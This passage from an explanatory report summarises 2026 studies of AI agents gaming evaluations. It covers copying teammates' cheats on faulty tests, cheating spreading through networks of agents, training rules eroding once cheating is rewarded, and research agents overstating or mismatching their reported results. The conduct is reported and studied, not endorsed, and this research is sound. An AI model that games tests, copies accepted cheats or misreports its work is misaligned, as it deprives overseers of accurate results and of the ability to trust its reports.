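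| Programming | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview, from April 2026, cheated less than Opus 4.6 in every case, and the instruction worked better on it. But a model can avoid cheating without telling anyone that the task is impossible, so these rates do not measure how often either model reported the problem.

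A model may also fail to apply a trained rule to new kinds of tasks, or stop following it once cheating earns rewards. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The trained models cheated less than the original on short writing tasks whose prompts revealed an exploitable grading method, but about as often on a set of impossible programming tasks.

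Khursheed and colleagues then continued training in programming environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on another set of impossible problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with the rule also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce their cheating. They still cheated less than the original model on the short tasks, so the rule had some lasting effect, but not in the kind of work where cheating had been rewarded. Automatic monitors also caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's.

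### When other agents' cheating succeeds

Doubt can also weaken without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

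In the team experiments, agents could read a file with their teammates' earlier code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. The share of agents that cheated was 94% among those that saw an accepted cheat in the file and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat gives an agent working code, and it may also suggest that cheating is allowed. Vaid varied the acceptance label to separate these two effects. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file cheated. The label therefore matters, but many agents copy a working cheat even when it isn't labeled as accepted.

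Permission can make agents more likely to cheat even when they have nothing to copy. When agents working alone read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 44% cheated, compared with 6% of agents who saw only an empty file.

Vaid also tried giving agents the correct diagnosis. A note in the file saying that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better when they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labeled "accepted".

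The effect on later tasks was less consistent. When agents started a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Over four rounds, the cheating rate on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in networks where honest agents posted no warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The models' weights never changed, so these experiments show only how strongly an agent's context can influence it.

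The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so a model can maintain sound doubt under this kind of pressure. How far that result extends is unclear. Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest shortcut rate of the seven agents in BaitBench. The newer model may be more reliable, or a plainly faulty test may be easier to question than a shortcut in the data.

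### Claims that go beyond the results

AI agents that do research usually write up their own results, so readers depend on them to report doubts as well as successes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

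Agents do not always exaggerate their results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results. The researchers reviewed the code and records of the agents' work and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, although 7 of 11 people had expected the agents to select favorable results. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on negative results too early, which would be too much doubt.

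An agent may also draw a conclusion that hardly depends on the data. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compares the conclusions agents draw from real data with those they draw from noise. Five of 11 datasets passed both of the paper's checks, and five failed both. For one dataset that failed both, the two sets of conclusions overlapped by 84%, so a confident answer would have been weak evidence of a real effect.

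*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A checker that only looks for each number in the agent's files accepts almost all of these. A stricter checker, which traces each number to the result it is supposed to describe, is usually right when it certifies a claim. But most claims it cannot certify are also traceable, so rejecting them all would discard many accurate results.
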